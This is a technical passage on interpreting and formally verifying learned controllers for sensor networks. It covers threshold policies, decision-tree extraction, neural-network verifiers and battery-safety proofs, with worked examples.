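For some problems, researchers can prove what the best policy looks like before anyone trains one. Many of these problems concern the age of information, which is how long ago the sensor took the receiver's newest reading. *Online Learning for Optimizing AoI-Energy Tradeoff under Unknown Channel Statistics* (2025) considers a device that must balance fresh data against the energy each transmission uses. The paper proves that if transmitting is at least as good as waiting at one age, it is also at least as good at any greater age. Under the best policy, the device therefore waits until the age exceeds a fixed threshold and then transmits, so a reader needs to know only that threshold to understand the policy.

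If the device harvests its energy, the threshold depends on how much charge the battery holds. Arafa, Yang and Ulukus (2018), in *Age-Minimal Transmission for Energy Harvesting Sensors with Finite Batteries*, proved that the best threshold falls as the battery fills and that, when the battery is full, it equals the long-run average age under the best policy. An inspector can compare a learned policy with both results. Suppose a node transmits at ages above 12 minutes with one unit of energy stored, above 7 with two, and above 9 with three. The rise from 7 to 9 means that either training went wrong or the node's situation differs from the one in the proof.

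Thresholds also make the policy much shorter. *Age-of-information minimization under energy harvesting and non-stationary environment* (2025) examines a node with ten battery levels, ages up to 100 and five levels of radio quality. A full table would have about 5,000 rows, but the same policy needs only 45 thresholds, one for each radio quality at each of the nine battery levels that allow a measurement. The threshold shape here is an unproved conjecture, though calculations support it.

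Designers can build the threshold shape into the learning. *Online Reinforcement Learning of Optimal Threshold Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Roy, Borkar and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that searches only among threshold policies. The method provably converges to the best policy if that policy is a threshold policy, and in simulations it learned faster than general methods while using less memory and computation. The restriction can help even when the threshold shape is slightly wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning to Minimize Age of Information with an Energy Harvesting Sensor* (2019), both measuring and transmitting use energy, and a threshold policy is no longer the best possible. A program limited to threshold policies still outperformed a more general learning method.

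A gateway that chooses which sensors to poll can use a different compact form. In *Adaptive Scheduling*, the gateway learns a number called the Whittle index for each state of each sensor, and polls the sensors whose current states have the highest indices. The index is the penalty for polling at which polling the sensor and leaving it alone would be equally worthwhile. For 15 sensors, polled three at a time, the indices take up about 600 bytes. An operator could read them as a priority list, although the list changes while the gateway learns.

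These results depend on simplified models. *Optimizing Version AoI in Energy-Harvesting IoT* (2025), for example, computes a threshold for each battery level, assuming that energy arrives with a fixed probability. Sunlight follows a daily cycle, so a real node may be right to save energy at dusk and use it freely at dawn, even if its charge and the age of its data are the same at both times. A departure from the theoretical shape is a reason to investigate a learned policy, but it doesn't prove that the policy is bad.

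### Extracting a decision tree

Many problems have too many states for a table and no known best shape for the policy. For these, an engineer can train a neural network and then fit a decision tree to the network's behaviour. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions, each of which usually compares one input with a fixed number, such as "Is the charge above 40 percent?" Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which specifies the action. A tree always has one more leaf than questions.

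Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an influential method called VIPER. It works in a loop:

1. Run the network in a simulator and record each state it visits and the action it chooses.
2. Give every recorded state s a weight, w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a). V(s) is the total reward expected if the network stays in control, and the minimum is the total expected after the worst available action.
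3. Draw a sample of the records, choosing states in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
4. Run the tree in the simulator. Record the states it visits, together with the actions the network would have chosen there.
5. Add these records to the old ones and return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weights make the tree most accurate in states where a mistake would lose the most points. If a node's battery is nearly flat, a long sleep might lead to 200 points and a short one to −100, which gives a weight of 300. With a half-full battery, the best and worst actions might lead to 250 and 247 points, a weight of 3. The first state is 100 times as likely to enter the sample. Step 4 matters because a tree's mistakes can lead to states that the network never visits, and the tree would not learn how to recover without examples from those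 states.

In the video game Pong, a tree extracted by VIPER needed 385 leaves to match the network's perfect score, while a tree from an older method without the weights needed 3,984. But the weights require estimates of future reward for each action, which networks trained with PPO, such as the Jindo Bridge policy, don't provide. For such networks, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. A large weight then shows that the network gives one action a much higher probability than another, which doesn't necessarily mean that a mistake would greatly reduce future reward.

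### Size and lost performance

The evidence on extracted trees comes from games, simulated robots and buildings, so it is only a rough guide to sensor nodes. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) converted networks for ten standard control tasks into trees of at most 1,024 leaves. Most of the trees scored about as well as their networks, and one scored better, but the trees for two simulated robots lost around half the reward. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a much smaller tree to a network that charges and discharges a building's battery. The network's reward is the profit in euros compared with the existing control.

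| Task | Leaves | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart | 2 | 200 | 200 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Pong | 385 | 21 | 21 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Half-cheetah, a running robot | 4,879 | 4,189 | 4,014 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Half-cheetah, with a different network | at most 1,024 | 8,898 | 5,023 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Walker, a two-legged robot | at most 1,024 | 3,917 | 1,815 | Ringer and Tokic |
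| Building battery | at most 32 | 568 | 29 | Butt and colleagues |

The building battery's tree earns only about 5 percent of the network's profit. Part of the loss may come from the tree's coarse actions. It can only charge, discharge or do nothing, while the network can set any current between −60 and 60 amperes. The network also uses 21 kinds of input, including weather and price forecasts, which is a lot for a tree with 32 leaves to represent.

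Results have been better for heating control. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) used a simulated heat pump with four inputs and five possible actions. They grew each tree by adding one question at a time, each time at the leaf that differed most from the network. Over 14 test days, the larger trees, with up to 32 leaves, came close to the network's reward.

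In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) replaced a heating and cooling controller with a decision tree and found no loss of performance. The original controller tries out random sequences of temperature settings on a learned model of the building. Its choices were inconsistent. In the same situation, it had a more than 10 percent chance of choosing the highest heating setting, 22 °C, and a similar chance of choosing the lowest, 15 °C. They ran it repeatedly in each situation and fitted the tree to its most frequent choice. In a simulated January, the trees saved 149.6 kWh in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson compared with the building's default controller, while the best earlier learning method saved 129.6 kWh and 32.5 kWh.

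Those trees have about 600 and 1,646 leaves, probably far more than they need. An and colleagues found that performance levelled off at 100 examples, and a tree fitted to 100 examples can't have more than 100 leaves. Additional examples made the trees larger but not noticeably better.

Engineers can also prune a tree afterwards. Ringer and Tokic remove the branches that a policy uses least, run it again, and keep the cut only if the reward stays high enough. This reduced one pole-balancing tree to six leaves without loss. On a sensor node, however, pruning could remove a branch needed for a nearly flat battery or a typhoon. Such a branch would rarely be used, and if the test runs include no such emergency, removing it would not lower the reward.

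### Limits of reading

A tree helps much more with tracing a single decision than with understanding the whole policy. If the Tucson tree is reasonably balanced, tracing one decision takes about 11 comparisons, while Dimmer's network needs 1,020 multiplications. But reading the whole tree means reading 1,645 comparisons and 1,646 settings, whereas Dimmer's network has only 1,053 numbers.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, produced about 40,000 simplified policies and wrote out those they compared as plain programs, one operation after another. They used running time to estimate the effort of tracing a decision, and program length to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. No type of policy offered the best balance between readability and reward on every task. The researchers did not test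 these measures on human readers, and the wording of a policy's questions probably matters too. A farmer can judge a question about soil moisture more easily than one about the radio-on time of the seventh-worst node.

A short program can go through all 1,646 leaves, so nobody has to read them by eye. The questions on the path to a leaf define the range of inputs it applies to. An and colleagues used these ranges to find every leaf that applies when a room is too cold, and checked whether its setting was above the room's temperature. In the Tucson tree, 88 leaves failed, so the controller would not have called for heat in those situations. The researchers changed these leaves to the middle of the comfort range. The Pittsburgh tree had no such errors.

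Even a short tree can fail over a series of decisions in ways that are hard to see. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 16 leaves from a network that played a simplified version of Pong, and the tree played perfectly in tests. They then used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, and found a starting position from which the tree could lose. In that position, near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not lose from there, so the imitation had introduced the fault. To rule out such cases, the solver had to check up to 40 successive moves, far more than a person could follow for every starting position. Reading the tree did help with the repair, because Bastani and colleagues could find a clearly bad choice in that position and add a single question to correct it. The solver then proved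 that the new tree never loses.

That difference between a network and its imitation matters most when the tree is only an explanation and the network stays in control. The building battery's tree leaves out whatever earns the network most of its profit, even though its rules look sensible. It discharges the battery when the charge is above 90 percent, and otherwise uses prices, forecasts and humidity. An operator who approved the tree and then installed the network would be running a controller they had not approved.

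Other kinds of explanation also leave important questions open. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, found that a network that orders platelets for a blood bank relies mainly on the age of the stock, but this doesn't show how often the blood bank would run out. For that, Gross had to check every state the policy could reach in a mathematical model, which gave a 2.9 percent chance of a shortage within 200 steps.

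An operator can install the tree itself, as An and colleagues propose for buildings, so that the policy people inspect is the policy that runs. Any loss from simplification then shows up as lower performance, which the operator can measure before deciding whether to use the tree. Butt and colleagues say their tree cannot replace the network, but they point out that it would still outperform the battery's existing control.

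A tree that will run by itself does not need to imitate a network. In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) argue that a small tree can waste its few questions on copying details of the network that hardly affect the reward. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likewise finds that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. Both papers search directly for the small tree with the highest reward, but the search slows as problems grow. Xiong and colleagues report that the 2023 method could handle roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states and sometimes needed hours to beat VIPER. The building-sensor problem of Fraternali and colleagues, with 200 states, would be small enough. Someone would first have to estimate from the light records how likely each state is to follow another, and the accuracy of those estimates would limit how good the tree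 could be.

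## Can single decisions be proved correct?

A neural network is a mathematical formula, so a program can analyze it even if people can't interpret it. To check a single-decision property, a program called a verifier searches the given range of inputs for one that leads to a forbidden output. If it shows that no such input exists, the policy meets the requirement everywhere in the range, including at untested inputs.

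### Bounds on a small network

An invented policy with two hidden units is enough to show how such a proof works. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are the shares of packets that two nodes have lost. The hidden units are of the same common type as Dimmer's, known as rectified linear units, or ReLUs:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

N is the number of times nodes repeat a message. The policy scores raising N as h₁ and lowering N as 1.4 × h₂, then takes the action with the higher score. The operator requires that the policy never lower N when both nodes lose at least half their packets, that is, when x₁ and x₂ are each between 0.5 and 1.

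The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and is always positive, so h₁ has the same range. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5, and the score for lowering N lies between 0 and 0.7. The score for raising N could be as low as 0.5 and the score for lowering it as high as 0.7, so these bounds do not rule out a violation.

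These bounds are correct but too wide. Raising N scores 0.5 only when both nodes lose half their packets, and lowering N scores 0.7 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.5. No single input produces both scores, but interval bounds don't keep track of which input produced which value. Cutting the range of x₁ in half solves the problem:

| x₁ | x₂ | Score for raising N | Score for lowering N |
|---|---|---|---|
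| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.25 | 0 to 0.35 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.7 |

In each half, the lowest score for raising N is above the highest score for lowering it, so the property holds throughout the range. It would fail if the operator extended the range down to 0.3, because with x₁ at 1 and x₂ at 0.3, raising N scores 0.8 and lowering it scores 0.98.

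### Splitting into cases

A verifier can also split on the hidden units. In the example, h₁ is always on, so only h₂ needs two cases. When h₂ is off, lowering N scores 0 and raising it scores at least 0.5. When h₂ is on, it equals x₁ − x₂, and raising N scores −0.4x₁ + 2.4x₂ − 0.5 more than lowering it. This difference is smallest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, where it is 0.3, so raising N scores higher in both cases.

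Once every unit is fixed as on or off, only weighted sums remain, and the search becomes a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a constraint solver that uses this fact. It first looks for values that satisfy all the linear conditions, then repairs any ReLU whose output doesn't match its input, and splits a unit into two cases only if the repairs keep failing. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) reports that Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier solvers could, and lists this delayed splitting among Reluplex's optimizations. Another approach, mixed-integer programming, gives each ReLU a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, and passes the whole problem to a general optimization program.

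Most of the leading tools now use branch-and-bound, which combines bounds with splitting:

1. Compute bounds on the outputs for the whole input range.
2. If the bounds rule out a violation, stop. If a trial input violates the property, stop and report it.
3. Otherwise, split the range of one input, or split one unit into on and off, and treat each part in the same way.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed. To get them, the tools bound each unit above and below with weighted sums of the inputs rather than a plain interval. This preserves some of the connections that intervals lose. One such tool, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition in both 2025 and 2026 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition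 (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

No known method avoids the worst case, in which each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof that the problem is NP-complete and identified the number of ReLUs as the source of the difficulty. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proved that the problem stays NP-hard with one layer and a single output. A method that was fast for every such network would also provide a fast way to solve a large class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One set of test cases in the competition encodes logic puzzles as networks with one hidden layer, so that any input that violates the property is a solution to the puzzle.

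This describes the hardest networks of a given size. In practice, many units stay on or stay off throughout the range, as h₁ does, and good bounds settle large groups of cases at once.

### Proved, violated or undecided

A verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time or precision and leaves the question undecided. An undecided result is not evidence that the policy is unsafe. The operator can then allow more time, narrow the range, train a smaller network, or accept a weaker answer. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that bound the probability of a forbidden action within the range instead of ruling it out.

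Anyone can check a counterexample by running the policy on it. A reported proof is harder to check, because verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer, none for an undecided one, and −150 for a wrong one. On the main problems in 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. SobolBox, a tool that relies on sampling when it reports a proof, produced 55 of them. The organizers also include problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reports a proof for one of these almost certainly has a bug. In the long run, the organizers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

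Checkable proofs seem increasingly important given how people now write verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Until checkable proofs are routine, an operator would do well to run at least two unrelated verifiers on any property that matters.

### A property for Dimmer

Dimmer's policy, which adjusts N for a whole network, is a good candidate for an exact proof. The requirement suggested earlier was that it never lowers N when the ten worst nodes each received at most half their packets and the last two rounds both had losses. The policy has 31 inputs, but this requirement fixes most of them:

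- The ten reception inputs are all −1, because the code turns any value of 50 percent or less into −1.
- The two inputs for recent losses are both −1.
- The nine inputs for the current N have only one possible pattern for each N.
- The ten radio-on times can take any value from −1 to 1.

N can't go below 0, so only the values from 1 to 8 matter. That gives eight queries, each with ten radio-on times as free inputs. Each query checks whether any combination of these times makes "lower N" score at least as high as both "keep N" and "raise N". If no combination does in any of the eight queries, the property holds. Since the network can't distinguish 50 percent reception from none, the proof would also cover a complete blackout.

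The 30 ReLUs have 2³⁰ on-off patterns, but at most about 53 million of them can occur. This is because each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary, and 30 flat boundaries divide the ten-dimensional space of free inputs into at most that many pieces. Each piece requires one small linear program. At a millisecond each, this would take 15 hours for one value of N, or about five days for all eight. Branch-and-bound should be much faster, because it rarely has to examine every piece.

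The competition's problems suggest the same. One set uses networks with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and allows 20 seconds per query. Another uses ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. Kaulen and colleagues note that proofs for these networks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows just under two minutes.

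All this is an illustration, as nobody appears to have published a proof or a counterexample for Dimmer's network. Tests give some reason for optimism, because the policy raised N when Poirot and Landsiedel jammed the channel for 30 percent of the time. But those tests cover only the readings that occurred. One special case can be checked without a solver. If ten or more nodes fail to report, the code enters the worst possible values for the ten it uses, which leaves a single input for each N. Running the network eight times would then give a proof or a counterexample for that case.

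The wording of the requirement greatly affects the work involved. If the operator wanted the same guarantee whenever the single worst node received at most half its packets, the other nine reception values would also be free. With 19 free inputs, the limit rises from 53 million pieces to just over a billion, nearly all the patterns that 30 units allow. Exact methods might still work, but the crude count no longer gives much reason to expect it.

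### Earlier proofs for data networks

Most published proofs about learned network controllers concern the internet and mobile networks. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes two versions of a tool called whiRL. The paper focuses on data networks because their policies are fairly small and each input has a clear meaning, so people can write sensible requirements. Both reasons also apply to Dimmer.

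One example is Aurora, a policy that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Aurora should not slow down when no packets are being lost and delays are close to their minimum. The first version of whiRL could find violations of such requirements, but could prove that a policy meets them only under strong assumptions, such as that the system stops after a few steps. The second version addresses this limit by reasoning about repeated decisions.

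Checks like these require someone to choose the situation and the forbidden action in advance. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues argue in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) that this leaves most of the input range unexamined.

### Comparing two decisions

Their tool, diffRL, instead compares two runs of the same policy. The policy π receives an input x in one run and a slightly changed input, x + s, in the other. The property limits the difference between the two actions:

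f( π(x), π(x + s) ) ≤ d, for every x in the range and every permitted change s

For robustness, every input may change by up to a small amount ε, and f is the size of the change in the action. For monotonicity, certain inputs may change in only one direction, and f is how far the action moves in the wrong direction. An operator can state either property without knowing the correct action for any x. For example, the operator only needs to know that a worse radio channel should not lead to a smaller allocation.

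To check the property, diffRL joins two copies of the network and lists the pairs of actions that would break it. Each pair becomes one query, which asks whether any permitted x and s make the two copies choose those actions. With 15 possible actions, and a shift of eight or more counting as a violation, there are 28 such pairs in one direction and 56 in both. The property holds only if every query comes back negative. Zangooei and colleagues gave each query 600 seconds and used up to three verifiers, based on constraint solving, mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound. They applied the method to three policies:

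| Policy | What it decides | Inputs | An expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMARS | How many blocks of radio capacity a group of mobile users gets | 19 | A worse channel does not lead to fewer blocks |
| Pensieve | The quality of the next piece of a video stream | 25 | A faster connection does not lead to lower quality |
| Aurora | Whether to send data faster or slower | 9 | More successful deliveries do not make it slow down |

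CMARS is the closest example to a sensor network. It is designed for a mobile-network base station, which has a similar task to a gateway that divides airtime among its nodes. Its smaller versions have two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each, and mixed-integer programming settled every query about them within the time limit. Each query involved two copies of the network, or 128 ReLUs in total. This is the best available evidence that verifying Dimmer's network, which has 30 ReLUs, would be manageable.

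The counterexamples were severe. In a version of CMARS that can assign up to 30 blocks, changes of no more than 0.001 in inputs scaled from 0 to 1 raised the allocation from 3 blocks to 29. The network had few devices and little traffic at the time. Zangooei and colleagues think training included too few situations like those that produced their counterexamples. Sensor networks are often just as quiet at night, and a gateway policy with the same flaw could give one node nearly all the airtime because of a tiny measurement error. Adding a layer to the neural network didn't reliably help, and for the version with 15 actions, the deeper network had more violations and more undecided queries.

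Pensieve provides the clearest evidence that network size affects verification. Zangooei and colleagues trained one network with 103,174 parameters and another with 27,142. The two earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but about 45 percent fewer queries were left undecided for the smaller one. Memory and energy limits already favour small networks on sensor nodes, so the designer may get this benefit without giving anything up. The choice of verifier also mattered, since about 60 percent of the queries settled for the larger network could be settled by only one of the two usable verifiers.

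They also checked copies of Pensieve saved at different stages of training. Violations generally became rarer during training, but some queries that the verifiers had proved safe at one stage became unsafe later. A proof, like a test result, covers only the policy it examined, so a controller that retrains every night needs either a new proof after each retraining or limits on what retraining can change.

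The results for Aurora depended on the range of inputs checked. All three verifiers proved all three of its properties when each input stayed within the middle 70 percent of its possible values, but mixed-integer programming found violations of all three properties over the full range. Because Aurora has nine inputs, the narrower range covers only 0.7⁹, or about 4 percent, of the possible input combinations. The proofs are also for a retrained version of Aurora that uses ReLUs, because the original network uses a smooth function that many verifiers can't handle.

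Comparisons of this kind are becoming easier to set up. Earlier versions of the standard format for describing properties to verifiers couldn't express properties that involve several runs of one network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version can, and that year's competition included a set of monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu.

The same approach could show how much one false report can change the output of Dimmer's policy, which was left open earlier. One copy of the network would receive only honest reports. In the other, a node sending a false report would rank first among the ten worst, the honest nodes would each move down one place, and the record of recent losses might also change. The query would test whether the first copy can choose "lower N" while the second chooses "raise N". With 60 ReLUs in total, it would be smaller than the CMARS queries. A counterexample seems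 quite likely, since the policy is supposed to respond to its worst-off nodes. In that case, the remedy would probably be to check the reports before they reach the policy.

When a policy does fail, designers can use the verifier during training. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) does this for an internet controller that sets how much data may be in transit at once. One requirement is that the controller not increase this amount when delays are already long. Each training step computes interval bounds on the controller's output and measures how far they extend beyond the permitted range. The reward includes this distance, so the policy is rewarded for coming closer to a proof. The resulting controller reduced the longest 5 percent of queueing delays by up to 78 percent compared with the original controller, while using the connection about equally well. The proofs cover large parts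 of the input range, but not all of it.

### Outside the proof

Even a complete proof for Dimmer's neural network would cover only the step from 31 input numbers to one action. It would not cover the ordinary code that picks the ten worst nodes, sorts them and scales their readings, so a sorting error could still cause a wrong decision. It would also leave out the nodes' own experiments with staying quiet and the arithmetic of the real device, which rounds every number to two decimal places.

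The proof also concerns reported losses, which may differ from actual ones. If interference starts halfway through a round, only the nodes that have yet to transmit can report it. Poirot and Landsiedel estimate that Dimmer may need two rounds to respond. Until then, it could lower N during heavy interference without violating the property, because the reports it has received still show few losses.

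This property also needs to be paired with another, because a policy that always outputs "keep N" would satisfy it. The operator could require, for example, that the policy always raise N under heavy loss until N reaches 8. Otherwise, N could stay at 1 for as long as a jammer blocks the channel, and the sensor network would lose most of its messages.

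## Can safety be proved over months of operation?

Checks on single decisions can't show whether a policy will eventually drain its battery. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between single-decision checks and whole runs in simulated robots. For many situations, they computed all the actions a policy might choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, and counted how often all of them kept a safe margin. One policy passed in 98.4 percent of situations but collided in 15 percent of its runs, while another passed in 97.4 percent and collided in only 4 percent.

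Closed-loop verification examines the policy and its environment together. It needs a model of the environment, a rule that gives the possible next states for each state and action. From a set of starting states, the verifier computes the reachable set, which contains every state the policy and environment could lead to. A requirement such as "the charge never falls below 10 percent" holds if no state in the reachable set violates it.

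### A battery followed day by day

The Jindo Bridge node of Jeong and colleagues makes a convenient example. Its battery holds 11.1 watt-hours (Wh), and it draws 425.5 milliwatts when measuring and 0.4 in deep sleep. If it is awake 10 percent of the time and otherwise in deep sleep, its average draw is:

0.1 × 425.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 42.9 milliwatts

This uses 1.03 Wh a day, so a full battery lasts about 10.8 days without sun. If the node is awake 20 percent of the time, it uses 2.05 Wh a day.

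Suppose an invented policy reads the charge at six every morning. If the battery holds at least 6 Wh, the node spends 20 percent of the next 24 hours awake, and otherwise 10 percent. The environment model assumes that the solar panel delivers at least 1.1 Wh between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. every day. That would be a dull day at Jindo, since the nodes in Jeong and colleagues' simulation were active about 90 percent of the time, which takes about 9 Wh a day. The next morning's charge b′ then follows from today's charge b, the harvest h and the consumption c(b):

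b′ = b + h − c(b), up to the battery's capacity

If the battery starts at 8 Wh, the verifier gets these ranges:

| Morning | Lowest possible charge | Highest possible charge |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.00 Wh | 8.00 Wh |
| After 1 day | 7.05 Wh | 11.10 Wh |
| After 2 days | 6.10 Wh | 11.10 Wh |
| After 3 days | 5.15 Wh | 11.10 Wh |
| After 4 days | 5.05 Wh | 11.10 Wh |
| After 5 days | 5.05 Wh | 11.10 Wh |

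The upper limit is slightly too high, because the node uses some energy overnight even after a sunny day. A safety proof is still valid because the ranges are an over-approximation, meaning a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some others. A proof that covers the whole set therefore covers every reachable state.

The lowest charge on the fourth day comes from a node that began the day with exactly 6 Wh and spent 2.05 Wh. A node that began with 5.15 Wh would have gained a little charge. Hermanns, Krčál and Nies (2015), in *Recharging Probably Keeps Batteries Alive*, prove that under the same load, the fuller of two identical batteries always stays at least as full. That ordering fails here because the policy spends more when the battery is fuller, so the verifier has to check the whole range of charges, not only the lowest.

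On the fifth day, the set stops growing. Every charge between 5.05 and 11.1 Wh leads to another charge in the same range, so the node can never leave it, however many days pass. Such a set is an invariant. To prove a requirement for unlimited time, an invariant must meet three conditions:

- It contains every possible starting state.
- Every state in it leads only to states in it, whatever the environment does within the model.
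- No state in it violates the requirement.

The verifier must also check the hours between decisions. If all the sunlight came late, the charge could drop to about 4.5 Wh by evening, still far above the 10 percent limit of 1.11 Wh. A few steps of arithmetic therefore prove that the requirement is met on every future day on which the assumptions hold.

### Dark spells and ageing

The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption about sunlight. If the model also allows days with no sun, the guarantee becomes much weaker than 10.8 days suggests. A dark spell can begin when the battery holds exactly 6 Wh, and the policy then spends 2.05 Wh on the first day. The charge on successive mornings is 6.00, 3.95, 2.92, 1.89 and 0.86 Wh, so the node can withstand three dark days but not four.

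Ageing shortens this further. Batteries hold less charge as they wear, and deep discharges wear them fastest. In Jeong and colleagues' wear model, one full discharge does as much damage as about 49 discharges of a tenth of the capacity. *Unseen Cost of Space Computing* (2026) uses a different formula for lithium-ion cells in satellites, in which the number of cycles a battery survives also falls steeply as the discharges get deeper. If the policy reads the charge as a percentage of what the battery can hold, its 6 Wh threshold shrinks along with the capacity:

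| Remaining capacity | Time from full to empty at 10% awake | Dark days the proof can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1 Wh (new) | 10.8 days | 3 |
| 8.9 Wh (80%) | 8.6 days | 2 |
| 6.7 Wh (60%) | 6.5 days | 1 |

A proof based on a new battery's capacity would not cover the same battery five years later. To cover the node's whole service life, the designer has to run the proof with the smallest capacity the battery could reach before the operator replaced it. Jeong and colleagues' simulation tracks battery wear, but their published battery equation has no term for lost capacity, so a verifier that used the equation unchanged would ignore that loss.

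The model also has to limit how soon one dark spell can follow another, not just how long each one lasts. After three dark days, the node's charge may be down to 1.89 Wh. In the dullest weather the model allows, the node gains only 0.07 Wh a day, so it needs 33 days before it can withstand another three dark days.

A designer could avoid most of this by adding a rule that keeps the node in deep sleep whenever the morning charge is below 2.5 Wh. Deep sleep uses only about 0.01 Wh a day, so the new battery could last about 41 dark days, ignoring self-discharge. But the node might stop measuring after the third day. On a bridge, a long dark spell may well mean a typhoon is approaching, which is when engineers most want the data. The battery requirement therefore still needs to be paired with a minimum number of measurements.

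### When the approximation is too coarse

An over-approximation that contains too many extra states can make a safe controller fail verification. Suppose the verifier recorded the ranges of charge and daily consumption, but not which consumption goes with which charge. It would have to allow for a node with 5.15 Wh spending 2.05 Wh the next day, although the policy never does this. The lowest charge in the verifier's range would then fall by 0.95 Wh every day and drop below the limit on the eighth, so the verifier would report a possible violation, even though none can happen.

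*Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) verifies a neural network that brakes a car when there is an obstacle ahead. Its main contribution is a method that keeps the link between states and actions. The method represents the car's possible states and the network's responses as star sets. A star set consists of a centre point and several directions, with limits on how far the set extends along each combination of directions. The same variables describe both states and responses, so each response stays attached to the states that cause it. An older method that lost this link could not prove the car safe because its errors grew too quickly. With star sets, Tran and colleagues found the whole range of starting conditions from which safety was guaranteed.

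The precise method splits a star set in two for each hidden unit that could be either on or off, so the number of sets grows at every step. Tran and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation because it encloses all the sets in a single one after each step, but this brings back some of the error. Marzari and colleagues note that such errors generally increase with the number of steps. This is a problem for a sensor node, which makes 240 decisions a month if it decides every three hours. Finding an invariant removes the need to follow every step. In *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Bacci (2021) used this approach to prove learned policies safe for unlimited time in three small control problems: a bouncing ball, a car that follows another, and a pole balanced on a cart.

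Current tools can handle somewhat more than that. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a verifier called CLIPPER on 12 standard problems. CLIPPER solves two that a leading alternative leaves undecided, an aircraft with 12 state variables and an attitude controller with 6. These are among the largest problems in the set. One node's charge, battery wear and time of day would fit easily within such limits, but the Jindo policy's 448 inputs for 112 nodes would not.

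### The chance of running flat

In a worst-case proof, four dark days in a row are either possible or impossible. An operator may prefer to know how likely they are, and how likely the battery is to run flat as a result. Probabilistic model checking can calculate this for a policy that no longer changes:

1. Begin with the starting state, such as a full battery on a January morning.
2. Run the policy on this state to get its action.
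3. Use the environment model to list every state that could follow, with its probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state until no new ones appear.

The result is a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The policy has already made all the choices, so only chance remains. Let pₙ(s) be the probability that the battery runs flat within n steps from state s. It is 1 if the battery is already flat, and p₀(s) is 0 for every other state. The program then works upwards from n = 1:

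pₙ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) × pₙ₋₁(s′)

The sum covers all possible next states s′, and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. For example, suppose a state leads to a flat battery with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a second state from which the probability of running flat is 0.02. The probability of running flat from the first state is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118.

COOL-MC, the tool that Gross used on the blood-bank policy described earlier, works in this way. It saves memory by building only the states that the trained policy can reach, then passes them to a standard model checker. A platelet shortage is mathematically much like a flat battery, because chance events and the policy's decisions fill and empty both stores. Gross also replaced the policy's medium-large orders with smaller ones and, without retraining, found that the chance of a shortage hardly changed. An operator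 could use the same method to calculate the effect of a node sleeping longer on winter afternoons. Gross looked 200 steps ahead, which would be 25 days for a node that decides every three hours. A full year would take 2,920 steps.

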